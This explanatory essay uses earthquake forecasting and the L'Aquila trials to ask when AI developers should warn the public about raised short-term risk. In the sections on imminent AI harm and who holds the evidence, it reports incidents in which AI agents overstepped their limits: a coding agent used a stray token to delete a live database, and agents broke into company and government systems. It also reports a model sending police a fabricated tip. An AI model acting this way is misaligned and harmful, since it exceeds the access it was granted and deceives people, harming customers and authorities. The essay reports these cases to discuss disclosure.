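# When to warn the public of a small but raised chance of imminent AI harm

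## The problem of a danger that is more likely than usual but still unlikely

Large earthquakes sometimes follow clusters of small ones, so seismologists who record a cluster have to decide what to tell the people living above it. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) illustrate the difficulty in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. They were the ten members of the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, which the Italian government set up after the L'Aquila earthquake of April 2009. In their example, long-term records for a small area give a 0.01% chance of a large earthquake in some short period. Small tremors that could be foreshocks then raise the chance to 1%, so a large earthquake is 100 times more likely than before but still has a 99% chance of not happening.

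An AI company or a public agency may learn that someone has a working attack on a program that much of the internet depends on, or that an AI system does things in testing that would cause real damage if customers used it. Such evidence can show that serious harm in the next few weeks is much more likely than usual but still unlikely. Keeping quiet leaves people unprotected if the harm occurs, but warning them will usually lead them to take precautions against harm that never comes. Seismologists have worked on this problem for decades. It is unclear how much of their answer applies to AI, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can react to a warning, and because a company may lose money by publishing what it knows.

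### Forecasts and predictions

The Commission distinguishes strictly between predictions and forecasts. A *prediction* states that an event will or will not happen in a defined place and period, while a *forecast* gives the probability that it will. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) gives an example of each. The statement that a magnitude 6 earthquake will strike within 100 km of San Francisco in the next 30 days is a prediction, and the statement that there is a 90% chance of one is a forecast.

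Forecasts and predictions both need a defined event, place and period, or nobody can check them afterwards. For AI, the "place" is a system or group of systems. "Hackers may soon exploit this flaw" is too vague to be either. An example of a forecast, though not necessarily a good one, is "There is a 5% chance that attackers will take over more than 100,000 web servers through this flaw before 15 November."

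The *background probability* is the chance of the event in an ordinary period of the same length, before anyone takes the new sign into account. In the Commission's example it is 0.01%. Dividing the current probability by the background probability gives the *probability gain*:

probability gain = 1% ÷ 0.01% = 100

The two periods must be the same length, since a month offers roughly four times as many chances for an earthquake as a week. Short-term earthquake models currently produce gains of 100 to 1,000, though Jordan and colleagues call these figures highly uncertain and largely unvalidated. Anyone deciding on precautions needs to know the current probability as well as the gain. A gain of 100 raises a one-in-a-million danger to only one in ten thousand, while a gain of 2 raises a 20% danger to 40%.

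The Commission points out that the 1% forecast in its example rests on more information than the 0.01% forecast, yet leaves the outcome *more* uncertain. A resident who assumed that no earthquake was coming would be wrong once in 10,000 such periods before the tremors, but once in 100 after them. So waiting for better evidence may not remove the uncertainty.

The Commission looks at two qualities in particular when it judges a forecasting method. *Reliability* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the periods given a 1% chance of an earthquake, for example, about one in 100 should contain one. *Skill* is how much better the method does than a standard reference method. A method can be reliable without being skilful. An earthquake above magnitude 4 will almost certainly occur somewhere in Italy during the next year, so a prediction of one would almost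 certainly be right but would add nothing to what the ordinary earthquake catalogue already implied.

### Why a yes-or-no alarm goes wrong

Officials and the public would mostly prefer a prediction, because they would then know whether to leave the house. A prediction can go wrong through a *false alarm*, a warning period in which the event does not happen, or a *missed event*, an event that happens without a warning.

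The obvious way to turn a forecast into a prediction is to choose a threshold and sound an alarm whenever the probability passes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that seismologists watch many towns for a total of 1,000,000 quiet weeks, each with a 0.01% chance of a large earthquake, and 1,000 weeks with tremors, each with a 1% chance. They should expect about 100 large earthquakes in the quiet weeks and 10 in the weeks with tremors. They could choose among three rules for sounding the alarm.

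| When the alarm sounds | Alarms | False alarms | Missed earthquakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Only in weeks with tremors | 1,000 | 990 | 100 |
| Every week | 1,001,000 | 1,000,890 | 0 |

If the probability of an earthquake never exceeds 1%, at least 99% of alarms will be false on average, whatever threshold officials choose. They can avoid false alarms only by setting the threshold so high that no alarm ever sounds, and then they miss every earthquake. Jordan and colleagues conclude more generally that if probabilities always stay low, any decision rule will have a high rate of false alarms, missed events or both. Residents who hear an alarm also cannot tell whether that week's probability is 1% or 30%.

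The tremors still have some value as a sign. *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* gives figures for the trade-off between time spent on alert and earthquakes caught, using a statistical model in which earthquakes set off further earthquakes. Out of 26 fifty-day windows that contained an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, alarms covering just 1% of the time caught 7, far more than chance would give. Extending the alarms to 10% of the time caught only two more, and extending them to half of the time caught another four. The total of 13 is about what random alarms would catch if they covered half of the time. A few of the large earthquakes gave a strong sign, but for the rest, adding more alarms helped very little.

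A yes-or-no rule could avoid both errors if seismologists found what the Commission calls a diagnostic precursor, a signal that shows with high probability the location, time and size of a coming large earthquake. The Commission reviewed the candidates, from radon in groundwater to animal behaviour, and found none that works. Fifteen years later, *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) still lists achieving a good hit rate without a high false-alarm rate as one of the main problems in forecasting large earthquakes.

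If a forecaster gives a 1% chance of an earthquake and none happens, the forecast was not wrong, because that was the expected outcome. An earthquake would not have proved it right either. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whether 1% was the correct number.

### What counts as imminent harm from AI

Harm is *imminent* if it would happen within days or a few weeks, if it happens at all. The Commission uses a shorter window of less than about a week for an "imminent prediction". A somewhat longer window makes sense for AI because repairing software across thousands of organisations takes longer than leaving a building. The harm can come from misuse, where people use an AI system to do damage, or from failure, where the system does damage that nobody asked for.

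PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, is a recent example of threatened misuse. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at Calif, working with AI, built working attacks. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, so PHP was no weaker than it had been the year before, but the chance that somebody would break into a great many servers within weeks had risen. Whittaker was among those who expected a wave of mass hacks when the fixes became public on 21 October 2026. The wave did not come, although Amazon detected some exploitation even before that date and many servers remained unrepaired at the end of the month.

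*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a failure at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, a coding agent, a program in which an AI model writes and runs code with little supervision, was working in a test environment there. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with its credentials. While looking through a file that had nothing to do with its task, it came across a token that gave access to the firm's cloud hosting account. With that token it deleted the volume where PocketOS kept its live database.

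The PocketOS incident shows the kind of harm involved but not the problem of when to warn, because the damage was already done. That problem would arise if a developer saw an agent use stray credentials this way in a test, or at one customer, while thousands of other customers were running the same agent. Most of them would probably be fine for the next few weeks, but one or two might lose everything.

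A warning about either kind of harm is more specific than a general statement that AI is dangerous. Italy's 2004 earthquake hazard map, which marked the zone around L'Aquila as one of the most dangerous in the country, was similar to the general statement. Builders can use such a map to decide how strong to make a wall, but a family can't use it to decide whether sleeping indoors is more dangerous tonight than on most nights. Likewise, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, it added that it expected such incidents to become more common. That may well be true, but without a specific system or period, nobody can take a precaution this week based on it.

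If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and the risk is the same every week, then the chance in any one week is about 0.02%. A general statement of danger, if it includes a number, provides this background probability. A warning of imminent danger adds the claim that the risk in the coming weeks is higher than usual, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### What the holder of the evidence can do

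Whoever has such evidence can stay silent or delay reporting it. OpenAI stayed silent after its agents hijacked a German wiki forum, according to a Reuters report summarised in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report that one of its models had sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing (*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both events had already happened, which made them easier to report than a mere chance of harm. But outsiders who never hear of an incident can't consider it when they estimate the chance of a worse one. Jordan and colleagues also doubt that silence keeps people calm, since in their experience informal predictions and misinformation fill the gap.

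Another choice is *reassurance*, which is a statement that the event will not happen or that there is no danger. Seismologists call the strict form an anti-alarm. Reassurance can do worse than silence because, if the event does happen, people who believed the statement will have dropped precautions they might otherwise have taken. It is tempting because, at a probability of 1%, a statement that the event will not happen is right 99 times in 100.

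A *restricted notice* goes only to authorities or to those who can repair or defend the threatened system. The Calif researchers took their findings to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and over the following months the biggest web hosts received fixes before the public did. Whittaker credits this arrangement with preventing many break-ins but attributes part of the outcome to luck. The flaws were also difficult to exploit, so the number of break-ins it prevented is hard to estimate.

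A *public advisory* tells everyone that the risk has gone up and recommends precautions, without ordering an evacuation or a shutdown. PHP issued one on 23 October 2026, two days after the emergency fixes, about a separate flaw that affected only websites with an unusual configuration. *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project considered the risk unlikely and prepared no emergency repair, but advised website owners to turn off one minor feature until the next routine release. This is about the easiest case for an advisory, because the danger was small and the precaution caused little disruption.

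The last possibility is to call for drastic action, such as evacuating the city, shutting down the model or taking the service offline. Seismology's one celebrated success came in February 1975, when Chinese officials evacuated a large population in the hours before the Haicheng earthquake, probably saving many lives. However, later researchers have questioned how formal the prediction was, and Jordan and colleagues note that similar schemes have had no comparable success since. In the PHP case, website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took their own services offline on 21 October (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Six weeks later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole response had been an overreaction. The absence of mass break-ins can't settle that, because one would expect it if the danger had been small but real,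 and also if the precautions had worked.

These responses can follow one another, and different people can choose different ones at the same time. By late October the PHP case had gone from a restricted notice to public fixes, and some operators had shut down their systems while others had not.

### Who holds the evidence

Evidence about earthquakes comes largely from networks of seismometers, and in Italy a public institute runs the national network. Evidence about AI is scattered among parties who may not know what the others have. The developer has the test results and the records of what its models did. Yet in the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the first to detect the intruding agent. It contained the agent and announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

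Outside researchers can also hold part of the evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, had found new details of that activity on the open web and brought them to the company. Transluce also found a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, and further activity on other government websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. The department then checked its systems and found no sign of damage. So the public agency that needs the warning may also be the only one able to check whether the harm has begun.

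Employees are in the most awkward position. An engineer who reads the test logs may see the sign before any manager does, but has no authority to publish it or to switch anything off. The engineer can report it to managers, but the decision is then made by people who are less familiar with the evidence and know more about how a warning would hurt the company.

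## What was said before the L'Aquila earthquake, and what the courts punished

In L'Aquila in 2009, too, the people who best understood the evidence did not do most of the talking. Italian courts then spent about four years deciding who was to blame for what the residents came to believe.

### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Tremors around L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy, became more frequent in January 2009. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), a legal analysis of the trials, reports about 50 that month, at least 60 that people noticed in February, and more than 100 in March. Most were small, but some led schools to evacuate.

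Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the Gran Sasso physics laboratory who lived in L'Aquila, believed he could predict earthquakes from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. KQED's *What Can We Learn from the Italian Earthquake Trial?* describes him appearing on television and driving a sound truck around. At least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. A large earthquake struck a week after the second, but a prediction is right only if the event happens in the place and period it specifies. Jordan and colleagues, who interviewed Giuliani, found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of that earthquake.

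His predictions alarmed people, and the national Civil Protection Department and the national institute of geophysics had to respond. They said that nobody had a validated way to predict earthquakes, that such swarms of tremors were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. These statements were defensible, but they left out the possibility that this small probability had grown many times over.

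The strongest tremor so far, of magnitude 4.1, came on 30 March. The same day, the regional civil protection office issued a press release saying it expected no further tremors. This went well beyond rejecting Giuliani's method, because it was itself a prediction, and the office had no better way to predict tremors than he did.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national department, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day. Most of them belonged to the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government on natural hazards. According to *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the purpose given in the official letter was to tell residents what scientists knew about the tremors. But in a phone call that investigators intercepted, Bertolaso called the meeting a "media operation" to reassure people, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Bertolaso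 assolto dall'accusa di omicidio colposo*.

The experts concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors "a sure precursor of a strong event". Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, summarises their view as being that a major earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, they reportedly concluded that a swarm did not increase the risk at all. That conclusion is very probably false, though the quoted one is true, because a swarm can raise the chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold and still not be a sure precursor of one.

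A few hours before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, recorded a television interview. He said that according to the scientific community "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", and he called the situation favourable. When the reporter suggested that people sit back and have a glass of wine, he cheerfully agreed. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* notes that the interview aired after the meeting, so viewers could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion. At the press conference after the meeting, De Bernardinis did not correct what he had said in the interview, and he added that nobody currently expected a tremor stronger than those already recorded.

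Small tremors can't drain a fault of its energy, although many people think they can. Jordan and colleagues give the rule that, over the long term, an active fault system produces about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. But a magnitude 6 earthquake releases about a million times as much energy as a magnitude 2, so the 10,000 small ones together release only about 1% as much energy as the large one. A swarm of small tremors also makes a large earthquake more likely.

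Many families in L'Aquila had a rule, handed down from father to son, to leave the house after a strong tremor because a stronger one might follow soon. On the night of 5 April two tremors shook the city, at 22:48 and 00:39. Because neither was stronger than the tremor of 30 March, they seemed to fit what De Bernardinis had said, and many people stayed in bed. At 03:32 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck, killing 309 people.

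### The charge

Prosecutors never accused the L'Aquila defendants of failing to predict the earthquake, as Eos pointed out, but many people still believe that Italy tried its seismologists for this. The idea spread early. The indictment so dismayed scientists that about 4,000 people signed a petition to the Italian president.

In May 2011 a judge sent De Bernardinis and six experts (three seismologists, a volcanologist and two seismic engineers) to trial for manslaughter and for causing injury through negligence. Prosecutors alleged that all seven had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured residents. The charge covered only 29 of the 309 deaths. According to the prosecution, these 29 people would normally have gone outside after the first tremors that night but stayed in because of what they had heard.

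In October 2012 Marco Billi, the trial judge, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had asked for. Billi accepted that nobody can foresee the date, place or magnitude of an earthquake, but he held that the experts could have foreseen the *risk* of one and that the law required them to analyse it properly. He called their analysis "superficial, approximate and generic", and he thought it made matters worse that they had gone along uncritically with Bertolaso's media operation.

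Legal scholars found this contradictory, because Billi said nobody could foresee an earthquake and then blamed the experts for not foreseeing the risk of one. The distinction between predictions and forecasts makes his position more reasonable than it looks, since it is often possible to estimate the probability of an event that can't be predicted. Crispi's account contains a better objection, which is that Billi appointed no independent experts and so never established what a competent seismologist would have said about that probability in March 2009. Without such a standard, it is hard to see how he could tell a superficial analysis from a sound one that reached an unwelcome answer.

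*The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*, published by Science in the net, finds another weakness in the case. The prosecutor argued both that the meeting was a media exercise with its outcome already fixed and that officials were waiting for scientific advice before deciding what to tell the public. These claims contradict each other, and the first implies that officials had at least partly fooled the scientists.

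### Why the appeal judges acquitted six and convicted one

On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six experts. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the deaths, acquitted him over the other 16, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended.

The appeal judges rejected Billi's legal standard. The 1992 civil protection law lists forecasting and prevention among the tasks of civil protection but doesn't explain how to perform them. The judges considered it too vague for anyone to be negligent merely by breaching it. They instead compared each expert's statements with the science of the time and concluded that they matched. Billi had also blamed the experts for not challenging the idea about the discharge of energy when it came up at the meeting. The judges replied that the experts could not be responsible for something they had never discussed.

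The judges then placed the duty to inform the public on the Civil Protection Department. In their view the scientists had been advising the department, and their invitation had included nothing about communicating with residents. This account is hard to reconcile with the official letter that *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* describes. Still, the judges could also consider the defendants' statements to the press. Only one of the six experts had given interviews after the meeting. He had said that earthquakes can't be predicted, and no witness cited his words as a reason for staying indoors.

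The judges faulted De Bernardinis for giving a scientific assessment when he was not an earthquake expert and had not yet heard from those who were, and for reassuring the public without any basis. They thought a careful official would have listened first and then published the experts' opinion. They convicted him of negligence, so it made no difference whether he believed what he said.

Some seismologists think the judges got the science wrong. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the judges saw no reason to think the swarm had increased the risk, and said that scientists had taken seriously the idea that small earthquakes can trigger large ones only since L'Aquila. But statistical models of such triggering had existed for about twenty years by 2009. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist at the University of Bologna, objected that although 99 out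 of 100 swarms lead to no major earthquake, a swarm "is still an important warning sign".

If Mulargia is right, the acquittals rest partly on a mistake. The judges also found that informing the public was somebody else's job. That ground doesn't depend on seismology, and it would probably still have cleared the experts of the charge that they had reassured people, but not of the charge that they had analysed the risk badly.

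On 20 November 2015, the Supreme Court rejected all the appeals, which came from De Bernardinis, the prosecution and the victims' relatives. Cavallo (2016), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, quotes the judges' reasons, filed the following March. The judges wrote that scientists must be free to inquire, and that their social responsibility begins when they make their work public. They added that a civil protection body informing people about a danger must give them scientifically correct information in clear and unambiguous language. Cavallo, who had long criticised the 2012 verdict, reads this as a powerful defence of science.

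Bertolaso, who had wanted the reassurance in the first place, faced a separate trial for manslaughter and won a full acquittal.

### How a television interview could cause thirteen deaths

To convict De Bernardinis of manslaughter, the judges had to find that his words had helped to cause particular deaths. Italian lawyers call this psychological causation. A statement changes what a listener decides, and the decision leads to physical harm. Nobody can observe a statement changing someone's decision, and in this case the listeners were dead and could not be asked.

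The defence argued that the residents had chosen freely, which broke the chain of causation. The courts disagreed, reasoning that information contributes to a person's decision if the person treats it as a good reason for that decision, whether or not the information is true.

Billi had relied on a theory from a cultural anthropologist hired by the prosecution. According to the theory, announcements by institutions shape how groups of people understand a situation and so how they behave. The appeal judges refused to treat this as a scientific law because nobody had tested it or knew its error rate. Critics had also pointed out that the anthropologist developed the theory from the testimony of the victims' relatives and friends, so using it to explain the victims' behaviour was circular.

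In its place the appeal judges used an ordinary generalisation from experience: people tend to act on what a public authority tells them about a danger, especially when it appears to have scientific backing. This showed only that De Bernardinis *could* have influenced somebody. The judges then needed evidence about each victim. According to Crispi, the courts looked at three questions:

- Did the victim find the message reassuring?
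- Did it make the decisive difference to the choice to stay indoors?
- Would the victim, having gone out, have stayed out until 3:32?

The evidence came from relatives and friends. For the deaths on which they convicted, the appeal judges found that the person had always left the house after tremors, had come across De Bernardinis's own words, was reassured by them, and then stopped leaving. For the other 16 deaths, they did not consider this link proved beyond reasonable doubt.

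Two invented residents show how such cases could differ. Anna has slept in her car after every strong tremor since January. She sees the interview, tells her brother that the worst is over, and stays in bed on 5 April. Her brother can testify to this. Her neighbour Carlo goes outside after only some of the tremors, and no witness remembers him mentioning the interview. De Bernardinis may have influenced Carlo just as much, but a court can't convict without evidence of that influence.

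The third question is the most difficult. Almost three hours passed between the tremor at 00:39 and the earthquake, on a night in early April, and someone who had gone outside might well have gone back to bed. Crispi doubts that anyone can reconstruct such decisions. He also reports the criticism that the appeal judges had shown only that De Bernardinis could foresee people feeling reassured, when the crime requires that he could foresee their deaths. That criticism seems weaker to me than the doubt about the three hours, at least outside a courtroom, because an official can see that an earthquake would endanger people in old stone houses without knowing that one is coming.

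Domenico Notaro, a contributor to *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2016), thinks that criminal law deals badly with failures of a whole organisation, and that the Supreme Court stretched the law of negligence to hold one man liable.

Italian judges blamed an official's carelessness for some people staying indoors that night, but civil judges have since blamed other victims for their own carelessness in doing so. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) describes a 2022 ruling on the collapse of a building in which 24 people died. The court put 30% of the fault on the victims because they had not gone outside once the tremors began. In 2024 judges refused compensation over the deaths of seven students. According to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*, the judges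 attributed the deaths to the students' own decisions and not to the reassuring messages from the meeting.

### Whether the trial taught experts to keep quiet

Many scientists feared that the case would discourage experts from giving advice. *The Italian quake inquisition* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) argued that if experts might be prosecuted for reassuring people and blamed for a needless evacuation, their only safe answer is "I really don't know". After the convictions, *Nature* called the verdict "perverse" in an editorial quoted by Motherboard, and reported that some scientists were already warning of a chilling effect. Ian Main, a seismologist who sat on Jordan's commission, said that worrying about prosecution would discourage honest opinions.

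Others thought the 2012 convictions punished bad communication, a view taken in Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict*. Popular Science's *Should Scientists Be Held Legally Responsible for Their Results?* (2012) compared L'Aquila with the British government's assurances in the early 1990s that home-grown beef was safe, despite the cattle disease BSE. The disease did spread to humans, and dozens of people died. Britain held an inquiry instead of a trial. The inquiry criticised scientists and civil servants for not openly admitting that they could not rule out the risk.

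Each view fits a different stage of the case. In 2012, the trial court punished six people for what they had said, or failed to contradict, in a meeting of experts. A scientist could reasonably have responded by refusing to attend the next such meeting. In the final judgments, the courts punished only a public statement that had no scientific basis. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought that outcome appropriate, but warned seismologists not to treat it as a vindication, because they also need to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

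The acquittals probably didn't remove the fear entirely. Enzo Boschi, one of the six, compared his four years as a defendant to crossing a desert, and few people would be willing to go through that even if they were sure of being acquitted. But most of the evidence that the trial silenced anyone is scientists' predictions that it would. None of these sources includes a count of how many advisers resigned or held back.

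The final judgments acquitted the experts who said little in public and upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official who talked, so a cautious official might decide to say nothing. In L'Aquila, silence would have been better than the interview he gave. But he could also have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, that nobody could rule one out, and that people who usually left their houses after a strong tremor should keep doing so. Nothing in the judgments suggests that a court would have punished him for saying that, whatever happened next.

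### "No immediate threat" from an AI company

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its coding agent sometimes uses stray credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did. Some customers hear about this and switch the agent off. A spokesperson then announces that there is "no immediate threat", and the customers switch it back on. A week later the agent deletes one customer's database. Like the interview in L'Aquila, the announcement has persuaded people to drop a precaution they were already taking.

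The legal consequences would be quite different. Italian criminal negligence law does not govern most AI developers, and the L'Aquila charges concerned death and injury, while the customer in this example has lost only data. KQED reports that policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the US precedents protecting weather forecasters from lawsuits look strong for scientific forecasting in general. Those precedents may not help a company describing its own product, because the company makes and sells the source of the risk and a weather forecaster does not.

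Reliance would usually be harder to prove as well. The people harmed by an AI failure are often further removed from the developer's announcement. If a car rental firm loses its bookings, the drivers stranded at the airport have probably never heard of the announcement. In cases of misuse, an attacker's deliberate choice also comes between the announcement and the harm. Customers will also have read security researchers, news reports and other vendors in the same week, so it would be hard to show that one statement was decisive. A business customer might still have better evidence than most of the L'Aquila families had, such as an email reading "the vendor says it's safe, turn it back on".

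A reassurance about AI also has less of a habit to displace. Families in L'Aquila had a precaution they all understood, which meant spending a cold night outdoors, but most users of AI systems have nothing comparable. A false reassurance is most dangerous for people who have already acted, such as the website operators who took their services offline in October 2026 and then had to decide when to restore them.

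Officials should hear

 from the experts before speaking for them, even where no court would punish them for failing to. An AI company's press office can make De Bernardinis's mistake by announcing that its researchers see no danger while they are still reading the logs. The temptation may be stronger for a company because it has a product to sell, whereas the officials in L'Aquila only wanted calm.

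The Supreme Court's division of labour is harder to apply to AI. The court left scientists free to analyse the risk in private because a public body was responsible for informing residents. An AI developer often holds the evidence and is also the only one in a position to warn the public. If it analyses the danger carefully but says nothing, there may be no civil protection department to give the warning instead, unless the law requires the company to report what it knows.

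## How a cluster of tremors becomes a tested probability

The judge in the first L'Aquila trial never established what probability a competent seismologist would have given for a large earthquake in March 2009. Models that could produce such a number already existed. On the morning of 7 April, the day after the earthquake, Italy's national institute of geophysics began making 24-hour forecasts of aftershocks as a scientific test. Jordan and colleagues report that these forecasts tracked the aftershocks reliably and with significant skill. The same models can also run before a large earthquake.

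In *operational earthquake forecasting*, a public body continually updates and publishes information on how earthquake probabilities are changing, to help people prepare.

### From a list of tremors to a probability

Forecasters start from an earthquake catalogue, which lists the time, place and magnitude of every earthquake that a network of seismometers has located. Around L'Aquila in April 2009 the catalogue was complete down to about magnitude 1.5. Below that, some tremors were too weak to pick out from the background noise.

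Seismologists have found three regularities in such catalogues. The *Gutenberg-Richter law* describes how many earthquakes of each size to expect:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes above magnitude M, a depends on how active the area is, and b is usually close to 1. Each one-unit increase in magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. If we expect one earthquake above magnitude 4 in an area over some period, we should expect about 0.1 above magnitude 5 and 0.01 above magnitude 6.

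The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake (the *Omori law*), so an area with 100 aftershocks on the first day can expect about 10 on the tenth day and one on the hundredth. The number of aftershocks grows exponentially with the magnitude of the earthquake that set them off (the *Utsu law*).

The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or *ETAS*, combines the three. In a common form, it gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time t as

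rate(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) ÷ (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here μ is the background rate of earthquakes that no earlier earthquake triggered. The sum adds a contribution from every earlier earthquake i, of magnitude Mᵢ at time tᵢ. The top of the fraction is Utsu's law, with M₀ as the smallest magnitude counted, and the bottom is Omori's law, with p close to 1. Forecasters fit K, α, c and p to past catalogues. Versions that also forecast where earthquakes will happen spread each contribution over the surrounding area, weakening with distance.

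ETAS is called "epidemic" because each triggered earthquake can trigger more. It makes no physical distinction between foreshocks, main earthquakes and aftershocks. Most triggered earthquakes are smaller than the one that set them off. When one is larger, seismologists call the earlier one a foreshock. Jordan and colleagues put the chance that an earthquake will trigger a larger one at about 10%. Since only about one in 100 earthquakes above magnitude 4 is also above magnitude 6, a single magnitude 4 tremor has roughly a 0.1% chance of setting off a magnitude 6. This is the main reason short-term probabilities stay low even when a town has been shaking for weeks.

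For example, an imaginary area might normally have one earthquake above magnitude 4 every four years, or about 0.005 a week. After a cluster of tremors, ETAS might forecast an average of 0.5 such earthquakes for the coming week. By the Gutenberg-Richter law, earthquakes above magnitude 6 are a hundredth as common, so their expected number is 0.005. An expected number this small is almost the same as the probability of at least one such earthquake, so the forecast is 0.5%. The same calculation with the normal weekly rate gives a background probability of 0.005%, so the probability gain is 100.

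Real forecasting systems often estimate the probability by simulation, because chains of triggered earthquakes are hard to add up by hand. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) tested a Californian model that simulates the next day 100,000 times. If a large earthquake happens in 200 of those simulations, the forecast probability is 0.2%.

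### How much a warning sign raises the probability

Forecasters can also estimate the gain without a model of triggering, by counting how often a sign has come before earthquakes and how often it has appeared in general. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability:

probability gain = share of events that the sign preceded ÷ share of all periods in which the sign appeared

Suppose that a sign appears before 30% of large earthquakes and in 0.3% of ordinary weeks. The gain is about 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100. Counting weeks shows why. If the background probability is 0.01% a week, then 1,000,000 weeks contain about 100 large earthquakes, and the sign appears before 30 of them. It also appears in about 3,000 of the ordinary weeks. That makes 3,030 weeks with the sign, of which 30 end in a large earthquake, or 0.99%. Dividing by 0.01% gives a gain of 99. (The simple division gives 100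 because it ignores the 30 earthquake weeks when working out how common the sign is.)

This sign has a gain of 100 even though it misses 70% of earthquakes. A sign that comes before every earthquake is nearly worthless if it is common. If dogs in some town bark at night before every large earthquake but also on half of all other nights, the gain is only 2. People who remember the barking after a disaster have forgotten the other nights when the dogs barked. The rule works for any kind of event and sign, as long as somebody has counted how often the sign comes before the event and how often it appears at other times.

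Jordan and colleagues give a count for the first share in Italy. Of 26 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more in about 60 years, six (23%) had a foreshock of magnitude 4.0 to 5.4 within 10 km and three days. An ETAS model gives almost the same share, 24%. But with only six cases, two more or fewer would move the share to 31% or 15%. The share also depends on how a foreshock is defined. Under this definition, and on the magnitudes that the Commission reports, the L'Aquila earthquake had no foreshock, because the magnitude 4.1 tremor came a week earlier and the two on the last night measured only 3.9 and 3.5.

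### The gains found in practice, and at L'Aquila

The gains that Jordan and colleagues collected from different methods vary widely.

| Method | Typical gain over the long-term forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Patterns of seismicity over months or years | 2–4 |
| Aftershock statistics, near tremors of magnitude 3 to 4 | 10–100 |
| ETAS, one day ahead | 10–100 |
| Foreshock statistics, a few days ahead | 100–1,000 |

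The probabilities usually stay below 1% a day. Jordan (2013), in *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*, writes that they rarely exceed a few per cent even over days or weeks.

For the day before the L'Aquila earthquake, ETAS gives a gain of 5 to 25 over an area of about 3,600 km² around the city. If the forecast covers only the area of about 100 km² where the tremors were happening, the gain rises to about 100, because the larger area includes a lot of ground where little had changed. In both cases the probability for that day was well below 1%. The method based on foreshock statistics gives about 0.8% over three days, roughly eight to ten times the ETAS figure. Jordan and colleagues consider even this difference only marginally significant, given how uncertain both methods are.

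Seismologists calculated all these numbers after the earthquake, so they don't show what anyone would have announced on 31 March. They do suggest that a careful answer would have put the chance at under 1% for the next few days, perhaps 100 times the usual level near the city, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. A resident could have used that estimate, which is very different from "no danger".

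### Testing forecasts on earthquakes that have not happened yet

A model can fit past earthquakes well and still fail on the next one. The San Andreas fault at Parkfield, California, produced six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 between 1857 and 1966. The US Geological Survey used their average interval of 22 years to calculate, with 95% confidence, that the next would come before January 1993, but it came in 2004.

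For this reason seismologists put most weight on *prospective* tests, which use only earthquakes that happen after the forecaster submits the model. An international group, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, runs such tests and fixes the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scoring rules in advance. Forecasters can't adjust their models once a test has started, and they take no part in the scoring.

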